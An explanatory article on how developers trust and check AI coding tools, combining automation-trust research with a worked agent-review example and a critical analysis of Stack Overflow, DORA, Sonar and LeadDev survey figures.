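# How much AI practitioners trust and verify the AI tools they use

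## What it means to trust a tool and to check its work

AI coding tools use large language models, which learn from text and code, to write, change and test software. Practitioners are people who build AI systems or who use AI tools professionally to write software or do research. They now produce much of their code with these tools, and a growing part of their research. They are still responsible for what they ship and publish, so they must decide how much to trust the output, what to do with it, and how carefully to check it first. Psychologists and engineers studied the same decisions in cockpits and control rooms decades earlier, and most of the terms for describing these decisions come from that work.

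### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is a person's stated belief that a tool's output will be right. Reliance is acting on the output, whether or not the person says they trust it. Verification is any check of the output before someone uses it, such as reading it, running tests, tracing a source or having another program inspect it.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance in a way that researchers still use. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a human or machine agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it. A stated belief is only the part of that attitude that a questionnaire can capture. Reliance is behaviour. Lee and See write that trust "guides – but does not completely determine – reliance". For example, an operator may trust a machine and intend to use it, but have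 no time to switch it on.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed the research and found a low average correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it. Those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. Task difficulty may partly explain why trust and dependence differ. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a hard task can make people depend on a machine more because they doubt themselves, but trust it less because it makes more errors.

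In software work, how much developers trust a tool doesn't settle whether they check its output. A developer may fully expect a change to be right and still run the tests, because the employer insists or because a fault would be ruinous. Another may doubt every line but ship it unread at the end of the week. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, describe a line of thought in philosophy that treats trust and monitoring as incompatible, because a person who monitors can be disappointed but not betrayed.

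Performing a check does not guarantee that it works. The catch rate is the share of bad outputs or dangerous actions that a check stops. A developer who opens every change and scrolls to the bottom has loosely verified all of them, but may not have caught any of the bad ones.

### Calibration, with numbers

Calibration is the match between how much someone trusts a tool on a task and how often the tool gets it right. Suppose a tool gets 80 of every 100 database changes right, but a developer believes it gets 95 right. She over-trusts the tool, because she expects 5 faulty changes in every 100 when there are 20. If she checks one change in ten at random and catches every fault in the changes she checks, she will find about 2 of the 20 faulty changes and miss the rest.

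Her colleague uses the same tool to rename things across a code base, where it is right 98 times in 100. He thinks it is right only 60 times in 100, so he under-trusts it. He spends ten minutes checking each of a hundred changes, nearly 17 hours in total, and finds 2 faults where he expected 40.

Whether he wasted those hours depends on what a fault costs. A check pays for itself when

chance of a fault × catch rate × cost of a fault that slips through > cost of the check.

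If a ten-minute check catches every fault, checking a renaming saves time on average only when a fault would take more than 10 ÷ 0.02, or 500, minutes to fix. He thinks the threshold is 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25, minutes, so he checks needlessly when a fix would take between 25 and 500 minutes. She makes the opposite error with database changes. The true threshold is 50 minutes, but she puts it at 200, so she skips worthwhile checks when a fix would take between 50 and 200 minutes. If the check catches only half the faults, all these thresholds double. If the renaming is in a payment system, where a single fault might take a week to fix, his 17 hours of checking were worthwhile, although his belief about the tool was still badly wrong.

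A single overall figure for a tool can hide these differences. Someone who does equal amounts of both jobs and rates the tool 89 percent reliable on each is perfectly calibrated on average but wrong about both. Their trust is low in what Lee and See call specificity, the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function or situation instead of the whole system.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews work that applies the same idea to behaviour. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Appropriate reliance means telling right advice from wrong in each case and acting on the difference. This is a demanding standard, because a person who accepts everything from a tool that is right 98 percent of the time will have an excellent record without meeting it.

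### What research on automation already knew

The founding text, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), describes process plants and flight decks where designers automated whatever they could and left a human operator to watch for failures and take over. Bainbridge argued that this gives people the work they do worst. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed to detect problems, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Operators also monitor a machine poorly once it has run acceptably for a long time. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

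The other half of Bainbridge's argument is about skill. Skill fades without use, yet operators get control back just when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. The company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, but then expects the operator to judge whether its decisions are good. She called this "an impossible task".

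The half-hour limit probably doesn't carry over directly to software, because a reviewer can leave a code change for hours, whereas a reactor operator has to respond promptly. The points about fading skill and about judging a faster worker carry over fairly well.

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley named three problems with how people use automation. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse is when designers and managers automate without regard for how it affects the people involved. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift for 24 hours and run aground. Their example of disuse is that some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

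Automation complacency is people's tendency to check an automated system less when it is usually right. Some decline is sensible because, by the break-even calculation, fewer checks are worthwhile when there are fewer faults. It becomes a problem when checking falls further than the faults do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, reports that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review also covers automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because their decision aid gave no warning, or make an error by following its advice. Training and instructions do not prevent this bias either.

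A trusting temperament is a separate matter. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire detected 53.4 percent of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7 percent. This is only one result, but it is a reason to be cautious about inferring carelessness from expressed confidence.

### From suggested lines to agents

In June 2021, GitHub, which hosts code for a great many software projects, released a preview of Copilot, a tool that suggested "whole lines or entire functions" as the programmer typed (GitHub, 2021). *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) dates this generation of tools to 2021–2023, conversational tools to 2023–2024, and agents to 2025 onward. A coding agent is an AI system that edits files, runs commands and tests its own work over many steps. When a test fails, the error message is added to the model's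 input, and the agent tries again. *Agentic Education* (2026) describes the developer as having moved from driver to reviewer.

Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of the security risks of building software by describing it in plain language, rank the arrangements by what a person still has to approve:

| Level | What the tool does | What the person approves |
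|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggests the next words or lines | Every suggestion |
| 1 | Writes fragments on request | Whether to copy each fragment into the project |
| 2 | Proposes edits across many files | Each set of edits |
| 3 | Runs commands, tests and installations | Single commands or risky steps |
| 4 | Plans, writes, tests and submits a change | The finished result |
| 5 | Starts tasks on its own | The policies that govern it, and exceptions |

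The steps to levels 3 and 4 matter most for safety. At level 3, the tool takes actions as well as proposing them, so a mistake can damage the developer's own machine. At this level, a coding agent shows the user permission prompts, which are requests for approval before it takes an action. The approval rate is the share of these prompts that users accept. At level 4, nobody approves individual actions, and a fault can reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the work.

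The levels describe ways of working, so one product can be used at several levels. The same agent works at level 2 for a user who approves each edit and at level 4 for a user who lets it run unattended in the cloud. Knowing which tool someone uses is therefore little help in judging how much they check its work.

### One change, from request to merge

Suppose an online shop wants to offer free delivery on orders of $50 or more. By custom, the shop counts the total after discounts, but nobody has written this down. A developer asks an AI agent to add the offer and doesn't mention the custom. The agent finds the right file but adds a condition that checks the total before discounts. A customer with a $55 basket and a $10 coupon will now pay $45 and get free delivery by mistake.

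The first check is a test, which runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. GitHub's agent works in its own temporary environment, where it can run the project's automated tests and linters (programs that check for bad style and common mistakes) before anyone sees the change. Tests only catch problems in the cases somebody thought to test. The shop's old tests, for example, include no order with both a coupon and a delivery charge. The agent adds tests for a $60 order and a $40 order, and both pass. But when the same model writes the code and the tests, a misreading of the request can end up in both.

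Static analysis, which includes linting, examines code without running it. It is good at finding known patterns, such as a database query that an attacker could hijack. The shop's pricing custom is not a known pattern, so the scan finds nothing. Scanners also raise false alarms, which Parasuraman and Riley identified as a common cause of disuse. These often arise because designers forget how rare the real fault is. Suppose 10 changes in 1,000 contain a certain flaw, and a scanner flags 9 of them along with a tenth of the 990 sound ones. That makes 108 alarms, of which 9 are real. A developer who has investigated eleven false alarms for every real one will soon stop checking the alarms.

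The agent saves its changes to the code base as a commit, then opens a pull request, which proposes the changes so that others can review them before they are added to the project. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, the page for a pull request collects the description and discussion, the commits, the results of tests and scans, and the diff, which shows the proposed changes to each file. Reading the diff is the oldest and most flexible check, but a diff doesn't readily show what the agent left out or how a new line will interact with a file the agent never touched. In the shop's case, the new line looks correct to any reader who doesn't know that the program keeps two totals.

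A colleague then reviews the change. Where a project requires approvals, GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that approval from the developer who requested the change does not count, so another reviewer must approve it. By default, a person must also click a button before the project's automated workflows run on the agent's changes, because those workflows may have access to secrets. Of all the checks, the colleague's review is the most likely to catch the delivery fault, because the colleague may already know the custom. But the colleague never saw the original conversation, has other work waiting, and sees that every automatic check has passed. These conditions are close to those in which complacency appears.

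A second model can also review the change. Since September 2026, GitHub has let an AI reviewer's approval count toward the required number of approvals (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and any new commit cancels the approval. AI reviewers miss problems, especially in large or complicated changes, and sometimes report faults that do not exist. In the shop's case, the reviewing model compares the code with the request, and they match.

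Somebody merges the pull request, and an accountant finds the fault in March. The agent's tests and the second model both missed it because they relied on the same incomplete request to define what was correct. Another check based on that request would have missed it too. If three checks each miss 30 percent of faults independently, only 2.7 percent of faults get past all three, but these checks were not independent.

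### Logs, experiments and surveys

Tool makers can log what people do, such as which suggestions they accept, which prompts they approve and how soon they merge. These logs cover far more real work than researchers could watch in person, but they don't show why people made those choices. Baltes and colleagues object that software researchers often treat a high acceptance rate as trust, when acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake. They add that employees of companies with a commercial interest in adoption co-wrote some of that research. A 95 percent approval rate could come from an excellent tool, a careful user who hands over only safe jobs, or a user who clicks yes to everything. Researchers who watch developers at work can learn some of these reasons, but for far fewer people.

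Experiments are the cleanest way to measure a catch rate, because the experimenter knows where the faults are, but the setting is artificial. Of the 22 experiments on appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and 7 used a simulated AI system. It is hard to say whether the artificial setting raises or lowers the measured catch rate. Novices lack the knowledge that lets a colleague spot a wrong total, which should lower it. But an experimenter has to include enough faults to count within an hour or so, which should raise it, because according to Bainbridge people watch far better when something keeps happening than when faults are rare.

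Surveys are the only one of these methods that measures trust directly, and they can be repeated every year with thousands of people. But they rely on self-reports, so respondents estimate habits they have never counted and may give the answer they think a responsible engineer should give. A question about trust in "AI tools" also combines the renaming and the database changes in one answer. Of two people who say they always check, one may run all the tests and the other may only glance at the screen. Given the low correlation that Patton and Wickens found, a fall in stated trust from one year to the next is weak evidence that people rely on the tools less.

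## What developers say about trust: the Stack Overflow surveys, 2023 to 2026

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, runs a yearly survey of people who write code, and since 2023 it has asked them about AI tools. The survey received 49,009 responses in 2025 and 30,903 in 2026, and the trade press quotes it often. It measures how much developers say they trust AI tools, and Stack Overflow rewrote the main trust question in 2026. Any comparison of trust in 2025 and 2026 therefore has to account for the change in the question.

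### Use rose and trust fell until 2025

The share of developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). By 2025 nearly half used them every day. The share who either used AI tools or planned to was 84% in 2025, up from 76% in 2024 (Stack Overflow, 2025).

However, Tech.co's *Survey* and LeadDev's *Trust in AI coding tools is plummeting* (2025) both report that the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025. Over the same year, the share who distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%.

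| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 44% | 62% | 79% | 83% (new wording) |
| Favourable towards AI tools | 77% | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Unfavourable | – | 6% | 20% | 22% |
| Trust the accuracy of output | – | 43% | 33% | different question |
| Distrust the accuracy of output | – | 31% | 46% | different question |

Some reports give 29% instead of 33% for 2025. The lower figure also comes from Stack Overflow, whose *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) describes a fall from 40% to 29%. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, uses both 29% and 33% in one article. Most likely, 33% counts everyone who chose "highly trust" or "somewhat trust", while 29% counts only "somewhat trust". This explanation is inferred from the arithmetic. The two versions differ by three or four points in both years, and The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools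 more than ever but trust is slipping* puts the "highly trust" group at 3% in 2025. If it is correct, 33% is the figure to quote.

Stack Overflow blames the fall on answers that are "almost right, but not quite", which take a long time to debug. That is plausible, but the survey recorded frustration and distrust in the same year, so it can't show that one caused the other. Stack Overflow also says that a neutral option introduced in the 2025 survey drew answers away from the others. The totals don't fit this explanation. In 2024, 43% of respondents expressed trust and 31% distrust, so about 26% had already chosen neither. That share fell to about 21% in 2025.

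The 2025 declines in favourable views and trust may reflect a change in who was asked these questions. In 2025, 16.2% of respondents neither used AI tools nor planned to. Suppose that only users and people planning to use AI answered the question about attitudes in 2024, but everyone answered it in 2025. If nobody changed their mind and none of the added respondents felt favourable, the favourable share would have dropped from 72% to 72 × 0.838, or about 60%, almost exactly the reported result. The same calculation lowers trust from 43% to 36%, most of the way to the reported 33%. This doesn't prove that the group answering changed, and a real decline in attitudes could produce the same percentages. But the actual decline in 2025 may be a good deal smaller than it looks.

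### The new question in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, reported that more than 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". The table shows the 2025 and 2026 questions side by side, but the rows do not correspond because the 2025 answers form a scale and the 2026 answers do not.

| 2025: how far respondents trust the accuracy of the output from AI tools | 2026: "How much do you trust the output from AI tools or AI agents" in your workflow (n = 14,304) |
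|---|---|
| Highly trust: 3% | I trust it when I can easily verify the output: 48.0% |
| Somewhat trust: about 30% | I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions: 16.3% |
| Neither trust nor distrust: about 21% | I trust it for low-risk work tasks only: 16.3% |
| Somewhat distrust | I do not trust it for most work tasks: 12.3% |
| Highly distrust (46% with "somewhat distrust") | I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions: 6.6% |
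| | Not sure / I do not use AI tools: 0.5% |

The 87% is the sum of the four answers that begin "I trust it", so it includes both developers who would use AI only for low-risk work and those who let it make important decisions.

A developer who thinks her tool gets about one change in three wrong, and who runs the tests on everything it writes, might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 because of those errors. In 2026, the answer that describes her is "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". She would move from the 46% to the 87% even though her opinion and habits had stayed the same.

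Other ways of adding up the 2026 answers are just as defensible. Leaving out people who trust AI only for low-risk tasks gives 71%. Counting only those who trust it for "many tasks", with or without important decisions, gives 22.9%. A headline saying that trust collapsed from 33% in 2025 to 22.9% in 2026 would be wrong for the same reason as the one saying that trust soared.

The starting figure of 31% is also odd. The published figures for trust among all respondents in 2025 are 33% and 29%. In Stack Overflow's 2025 announcement, 31% is the share who *distrusted* AI output in 2024. It is unclear whether someone copied the wrong number or calculated trust in a third way, but the comparison would be unsound with any starting figure from the old question.

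The most popular answer in 2026, "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", also fits poorly with trust in Lee and See's sense, which requires uncertainty, because verifying the output removes much of that uncertainty. The answer is closer to a rule for when to rely on a tool. Some of the 48% who chose it may have meant that AI is more accurate on the kinds of work that tests can check. We can't tell them apart from those who simply meant that they check first. We also can't tell from this answer whether anyone does check, which other surveys have asked about directly.

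The answers also overlap, and respondents could choose only one. Many people presumably trust AI only for low-risk tasks and only when they can verify the result. The 16.3% who chose "low-risk work tasks only" are therefore a minimum for that view, and the true share could be much higher. Stack Overflow merges the two answers in its own summary, saying that 48% trust AI only for low-risk, easily verifiable tasks, although the answer those respondents chose doesn't mention risk.

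Loose paraphrase had already distorted a result in 2025. Stack Overflow announced that year that 75.3% of users don't trust AI answers, which is hard to reconcile with the 46% who distrusted them on the main question. The 75.3% came from a question about why developers would still ask another person for help in a future where AI can do most coding tasks. According to Stack Overflow's blog, they would ask a person *when* they don't trust the AI's answer, and someone who trusts AI nearly all the time could agree with that.

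### What the surveys can still compare

The question about attitudes changed much less. In 2025, 59.7% of respondents were favourable towards using AI tools in their work and 20.4% were unfavourable. In 2026, 62.0% were favourable and 21.5% were unfavourable (n = 14,428), so fewer were in between. If trust had really almost tripled in a year, it would be strange for the favourable share to rise by only about two points and for the unfavourable share to rise too.

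Trust in AI and attitudes towards it can differ. In 2025, people learning to code were slightly more likely than respondents as a whole to trust the accuracy of AI (37.4% against 33%), but less likely to view it favourably (52.8% against 59.7%). Trust could change a lot without attitudes changing. Still, both fell from 2024 to 2025, among learners and in the whole sample, so attitudes are probably the best available guide to how trust changed after 2025, and they suggest it changed little.

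The figures for AI tool use are roughly comparable across the years, although the question changed in 2026. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the earlier surveys asked about AI in the respondent's "development process", while the 2026 survey asked about their role at work and had them tick the kinds of tool they use. A developer who drafts emails with a chatbot but never uses AI on code could answer no to the old question and tick a box in the new one. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives 83% for 2026. The rise from 79% is small enough that such developers could account for it.

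### Experience, frequency of use and kinds of task

Experienced developers are the most suspicious. In the 2025 survey, 20% of them highly distrusted AI output and about 3% highly trusted it, according to The Decoder. Among learners, 6.1% highly trusted it. Experienced developers may be better at spotting faults, or they may work on harder code, where the tools fail more often. The survey didn't measure how often each person's tool was right, so its results don't show whether experienced developers or learners were better calibrated.

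People who use AI more also think better of it. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 71% of daily users view AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. In a smaller poll, reported in Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named lack of trust in the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Using the tools may build trust, or people who distrust them may use them less. Both are probably happening, but surveys of different people each year can't separate the two effects.

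The 2026 survey also asked what developers use AI for. In Stack Overflow's summary, 67% generate code in areas they already know and 61% use AI for debugging, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live systems that customers depend on. This is what one would expect from the break-even rule for checking. A developer can judge code in a familiar area quickly, and a fault found before release usually does little harm, but a wrong command on a live system can do damage before anyone checks it.

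The 20% figure makes refusal look somewhat more common than it is, because the other 80% includes many developers who never operate production systems. Refusal is clearer for communication, where 46% don't use AI and don't plan to, according to Ardan Labs, a training company. In 2025 nearly 77% said that vibe coding, which Stack Overflow defined as generating software from prompts, was not part of their professional work.

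Ardan Labs observes that some development work has clear feedback, since a programmer can compile code and run tests, while communication depends more on judgement and context. That would help explain why 75% of respondents rate AI as useful for implementation and only 35% for communication. But 58% of respondents use AI to write or improve tests, so some changes that seem easy to verify may have passed only the tool's own tests.

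### Who answers the survey

Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list, and anyone may take part, so they are not a random sample of developers. In 2025, 82% of respondents visited the site at least several times a month, and 35% said they had gone there after running into problems with an AI answer. Developers who are satisfied with their AI tool's answers have less reason to visit, and so are less likely to see the survey. This probably lowers measured trust, though it is unknown by how much. AI enthusiasts may also be more willing than others to fill in a questionnaire about AI, which would raise it.

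The survey's size does not solve this problem. A random sample of 14,304 people would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, which would make a rise from 60% to 62% look reliable. But that margin covers only random sampling error, and a change in the mix of countries alone can move the result by more. In 2025, 56% of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. If Germany's share of the sample fell by 10 percentage points and India's rose by the same amount, overall trust would rise by 3.4 points with no change of opinion in either country.

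The number of responses fell by 37% between 2025 and 2026, and fewer than half of the 2026 respondents answered the trust question. Only 0.5% of those who answered it chose "Not sure / I do not use AI tools", although 17% of respondents use no AI tools at work. Most non-users must have either not answered the question or picked another option, perhaps "I do not trust it for most work tasks". Comparisons within a single year, such as daily users against everyone else, avoid the changing sample but still describe only people who use Stack Overflow.

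Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject. It licenses its archive to AI developers as verified knowledge, and in its 2025 announcement it went straight from falling trust to the need for "a trusted human intelligence layer". To its credit, it publishes the counts for every answer, so anyone can redo the calculation behind the 87%.

### Google's DORA survey as a cross-check

DORA, a Google research programme, studies how teams build and release software. Its 2025 survey asked "how much did you trust the quality of AI-generated output at work" over the previous three months, with five possible answers from "not at all" to "a great deal" (DORA's *Survey Questions* lists them all). Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) reports that 4% trusted it a great deal, 20% a lot, 23% a little and 7% not at all, which leaves 46% who trusted it "somewhat".

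The lowest answer on DORA's scale is no trust, so respondents cannot report active distrust. On this scale, 70% trusted AI output at least somewhat in 2025, compared with 33% in Stack Overflow's survey that year. The DORA figure rises to 93% if it includes people who trusted AI output "a little". Stack Overflow grouped its own answers in roughly this way in 2026, when it announced a huge increase to nearly everyone having "some level of trust". DORA's data could have supported the same claim about nearly everyone a year earlier.

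The two surveys differ even on whether trust rose or fell. According to TechTarget (2025), the share of DORA respondents with little or no trust fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while Stack Overflow found that distrust rose by 15 points. TechTarget also says that the share who trusted AI at least "somewhat" fell from 87.9% to 70%, but this can't be right, because the 2024 figures of 39.2% and 87.9% add up to 127%. Some people must have been counted in both groups, most likely those who answered "a little". Without them in the second group, the share who trusted AI at least "somewhat" rose from about 61% to 70%. This makes a general loss of trust among developers in 2025 harder to believe, and lends some support to the idea that Stack Overflow's drop came partly from who answered.

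DORA asked about reliance and trust separately. In 2025, 65% of respondents relied on AI at least moderately (37% a moderate amount, 20% a lot and 8% a great deal), while 30% had little or no trust in its output. The totals don't show how much these two groups overlap, so anywhere from none to 30% of respondents could have been relying at least moderately on output in which they had little or no trust.

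## What developers say about checking: the Sonar and LeadDev surveys

Sonar and LeadDev each asked developers whether they check what AI tools write. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025 and published the results in January 2026. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, published responses from 377 engineers and engineering leaders in November 2026. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, paid for LeadDev's survey. Sonar and CodeRabbit both gain customers when developers worry about unchecked code, so the full answers matter more than the headlines.

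### Where the 96% and the 48% come from

According to Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), 96% of developers "don't fully trust that AI-generated code is functionally correct", but only 48% always check it before committing. Respondents rated two statements on a five-point scale, and for these figures Sonar counted only "completely agree" as full trust or as always checking.

| | "I trust that AI code is functionally correct" | "I always check my AI-generated or assisted code before committing it" |
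|---|---|---|
| Completely agree | 4% | 48% |
| Somewhat agree | 25% | 27% |
| Neither | 23% | 11% |
| Somewhat disagree | 31% | 11% |
| Completely disagree | 17% | 3% |

On trust, 29% agreed and 48% disagreed. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, a similar 33% trusted AI output and 46% distrusted it, so the 96% reflects a familiar opinion measured in a new way. Few careful engineers would completely agree that anyone's code is correct. When Sonar asked whether AI code was poorer than code written by developers, only 27% of respondents at large companies and 37% at small ones agreed, so most of the 96% didn't say that it was worse.

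75% agreed at least somewhat that they always check, and 14% disagreed. Those who chose "somewhat agree" most likely meant that they usually check, because a developer who checks 95 of every 100 changes can't honestly choose "completely agree".

The 48% is also hard to interpret because about 15% of respondents only manage developers, and it is unclear how they understood a statement about code they commit themselves. Among people who write code, the share who completely agreed could be anywhere from 39%, if all of these managers completely agreed, to 56%, if none did.

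Some press coverage greatly overstated the survey results. The headline of ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* said that nearly half of developers don't check AI-generated code, when nearly half said they *always* check it. It also gave the effort of reviewing AI code as their reason, but Sonar asked about effort in a separate question. BetaNews' *Developers don’t trust AI-generated code* dropped the word "fully" when reporting the 96% who don't fully trust AI-generated code. TechRadar's *Devs don't trust AI code* correctly reported that 52% don't always check it.

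### Do developers distrust the code and ship it anyway?

This popular reading combines answers to two statements, and Sonar's totals don't show how each person answered both. Since 96% of respondents don't fully trust AI code and 52% don't always check it, at least 48% must be in both groups. But that overlap includes people who somewhat trust their tool and read nearly everything it writes.

Respondents who disagreed with both statements fit the popular reading best. They make up between 0% and 14% of all respondents, or about 7% if the two answers were unrelated. The 48% who distrusted AI code could even be the same people as the 48% who always checked it.

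Committed code can also sit on a developer's own branch for days and go through tests, scans and a colleague's review before it ships. A developer who commits a change without looking at it may be counting on these later checks. In Sonar's survey, 95% of respondents put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial. Of the 799 people who answered a question about static analysis, 57% said their company or team ran it on AI-generated code.

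Later checks don't fully replace the author's own, because the author and the reviewer may each assume that the other reads the code. Sonar also didn't define "check", so the 48% may cover very different habits.

Part of the gap remains. A quarter of respondents did not agree even somewhat that they always check AI code before committing it. Because a responsible engineer is supposed to say they always check, the share who sometimes commit AI code unchecked is probably higher than a quarter, and may well be above half. The harm depends on the code. Among respondents, 88% said their teams used AI for prototypes and 58% said they used it for business-critical or mission-critical services. Skipping a check on a prototype can be sensible under the break-even rule, but Sonar's results don't show which kind of code people left unchecked.

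### The effort of checking

Sonar found that 38% of respondents thought AI-generated code took more effort to review than code written by developers, while 27% thought it took less. Most (61%) also agreed that AI often produces code that "looks correct but isn't reliable", which may explain the extra effort. Reviewers often use untidy code as a clue to where the author was confused, and they lose that clue when the code is polished.

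Respondents with at least 20 years' experience were less likely than those with ten years or less to find AI code harder to review (29% against 40%) or to say that it looks correct but isn't reliable (48% against 66%). This seems to conflict with Stack Overflow's finding that experienced developers are the most suspicious of AI output. Sonar suggests that veterans choose their uses of AI more carefully or believe they can catch its mistakes. If they can catch them, they could distrust the output more and still find it less trouble. Neither survey tested whether veterans catch more mistakes than less experienced developers.

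The amount of AI code to check has grown quickly. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027*, published by November 2026, puts AI's share of committed code at 65%. Respondents to the previous edition estimated the share at 42% and expected it to reach 55% in 2026 and 65% only in 2027. Even if developers commit no more code than before, a rise from 42% to 65% means about 55% more AI code. But these figures are people's guesses about their own work, and the earlier edition counted code that AI had "significantly assisted" as well as code it had generated.

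The new edition also reports that 76% of developers can't verify AI code fast enough. This figure measures capacity, so it doesn't show whether the share who always check has risen or fallen from 48%. Developers who can't keep up might let changes wait in a queue, which wouldn't reduce the quality of checking, but they might instead check fewer changes or check each one less carefully.

### What reviewers understand

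LeadDev's survey covers review before merging, a later step than the commit in Sonar's question. Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. This is further evidence that developers don't simply ship code they distrust. Only 325 people finished the questionnaire, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about five percentage points.

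The answers about understanding are more worrying. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. "Very confident" is another extreme option, and people can misjudge how well they understand a colleague's code too. But answers to a separate question also suggest incomplete understanding, with 58% saying they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% saying they mostly checked that it ran and passed its tests.

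A reviewer who understands the intent of a change can catch one that does the wrong job. But that understanding doesn't help much with catching a fault in one line, or an omission in the request itself, as in the free-delivery example. For that, a reviewer has to know how the rest of the system works. Only 18% of respondents said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the architecture and how much else it could break. 68% said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, which makes it hard to spend limited time where a fault would do the most harm.

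Larger changes add to the difficulty. In the same survey, 67% said pull requests had grown larger since their organisations adopted AI tools, and half said each developer was opening at least 25% more of them. Review had slowed down according to 38% of respondents, while 25% said it had sped up.

### Agents that review their own work

Kerner's headline figure is that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those agents wrote. But 82% said that developers manually review most or all AI code, so for at least 29% of respondents, the agent's review is in addition to a person's. At most 18% can work in places where agents review their own code and people leave much of it unread.

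An agent's review of its own code can catch slips, such as a forgotten case or a broken import, but it has the same weakness as tests the agent writes for itself. Paul Nashawaty, an analyst Kerner interviewed, would use AI in review but wouldn't let the agent that generated the code do the final check.

The survey also found that 74% always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags. This helps catch false alarms but not faults the tool missed, so a team could verify every flag and still miss many faults.

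Only 14% of respondents said their organisations had clearly defined, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code. Another 42% said their organisations applied guidelines inconsistently, and 42% said each team decided for itself. In Sonar's survey, between 10% and 18% of respondents, depending on company size, had well-defined guidelines or automated checks specifically for AI code, an average of about 14%. However, a team that holds all code to one strict standard would have answered no to Sonar's question, so the figure may leave out some teams that do have clear rules.

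Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind* puts the share of teams with a "fully governed approach" to overseeing AI coding tools higher, at 30%. That figure comes from a March 2026 survey of 831 engineers. It doesn't contradict the 14%, because governance can cover which tools people may use and what data they may paste into them. The magazine calls the survey independent, but a research firm carried it out for Black Duck, which sells software security testing.

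### Who paid, and who else has asked

Sonar's report ends with a chapter that presents its product, SonarQube, as the "essential verification layer for AI code". Sonar says developers who don't use SonarQube are 80% more likely to report that AI made outages more frequent, based on 7% of non-users and 4% of users reporting this. Its web summary describes the same three-point difference as users being "44% less likely" to experience outages caused by AI code. Companies that buy SonarQube may differ from others in size, budget or caution, any of which could explain the difference.

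The 48% and the 57% may both be too high for developers in general because of how respondents were recruited. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, a post on its user forum, thanks members for taking part, and people who belong to a forum about code-checking software probably check more than average.

CodeRabbit has a more specific interest because it sells a separate code reviewer, and a finding that agents review their own code is a good argument for buying one. The headline favors the sponsor, but that doesn't mean the 47% is wrong.

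Other surveys give mixed support to the claim that developers ship code they distrust:

- ITPro's *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* (2026) reports that 60% of organisations ship untested code, and that 32% admit to doing so knowingly. The source is Tricentis, which sells testing software. The share was 63% in 2025, so it fell slightly while AI use was growing.
- Cloudsmith, which sells a service for managing software packages, found that 67% of developers actively review code before deployment, according to ITPro.
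- LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reports that 35% of teams won't ship their own AI-generated code because they can't assess the risk. Given how widely developers use these tools, many of those teams are presumably holding back some of the code and not all of it. Even so, this is distrust leading people *not* to ship.

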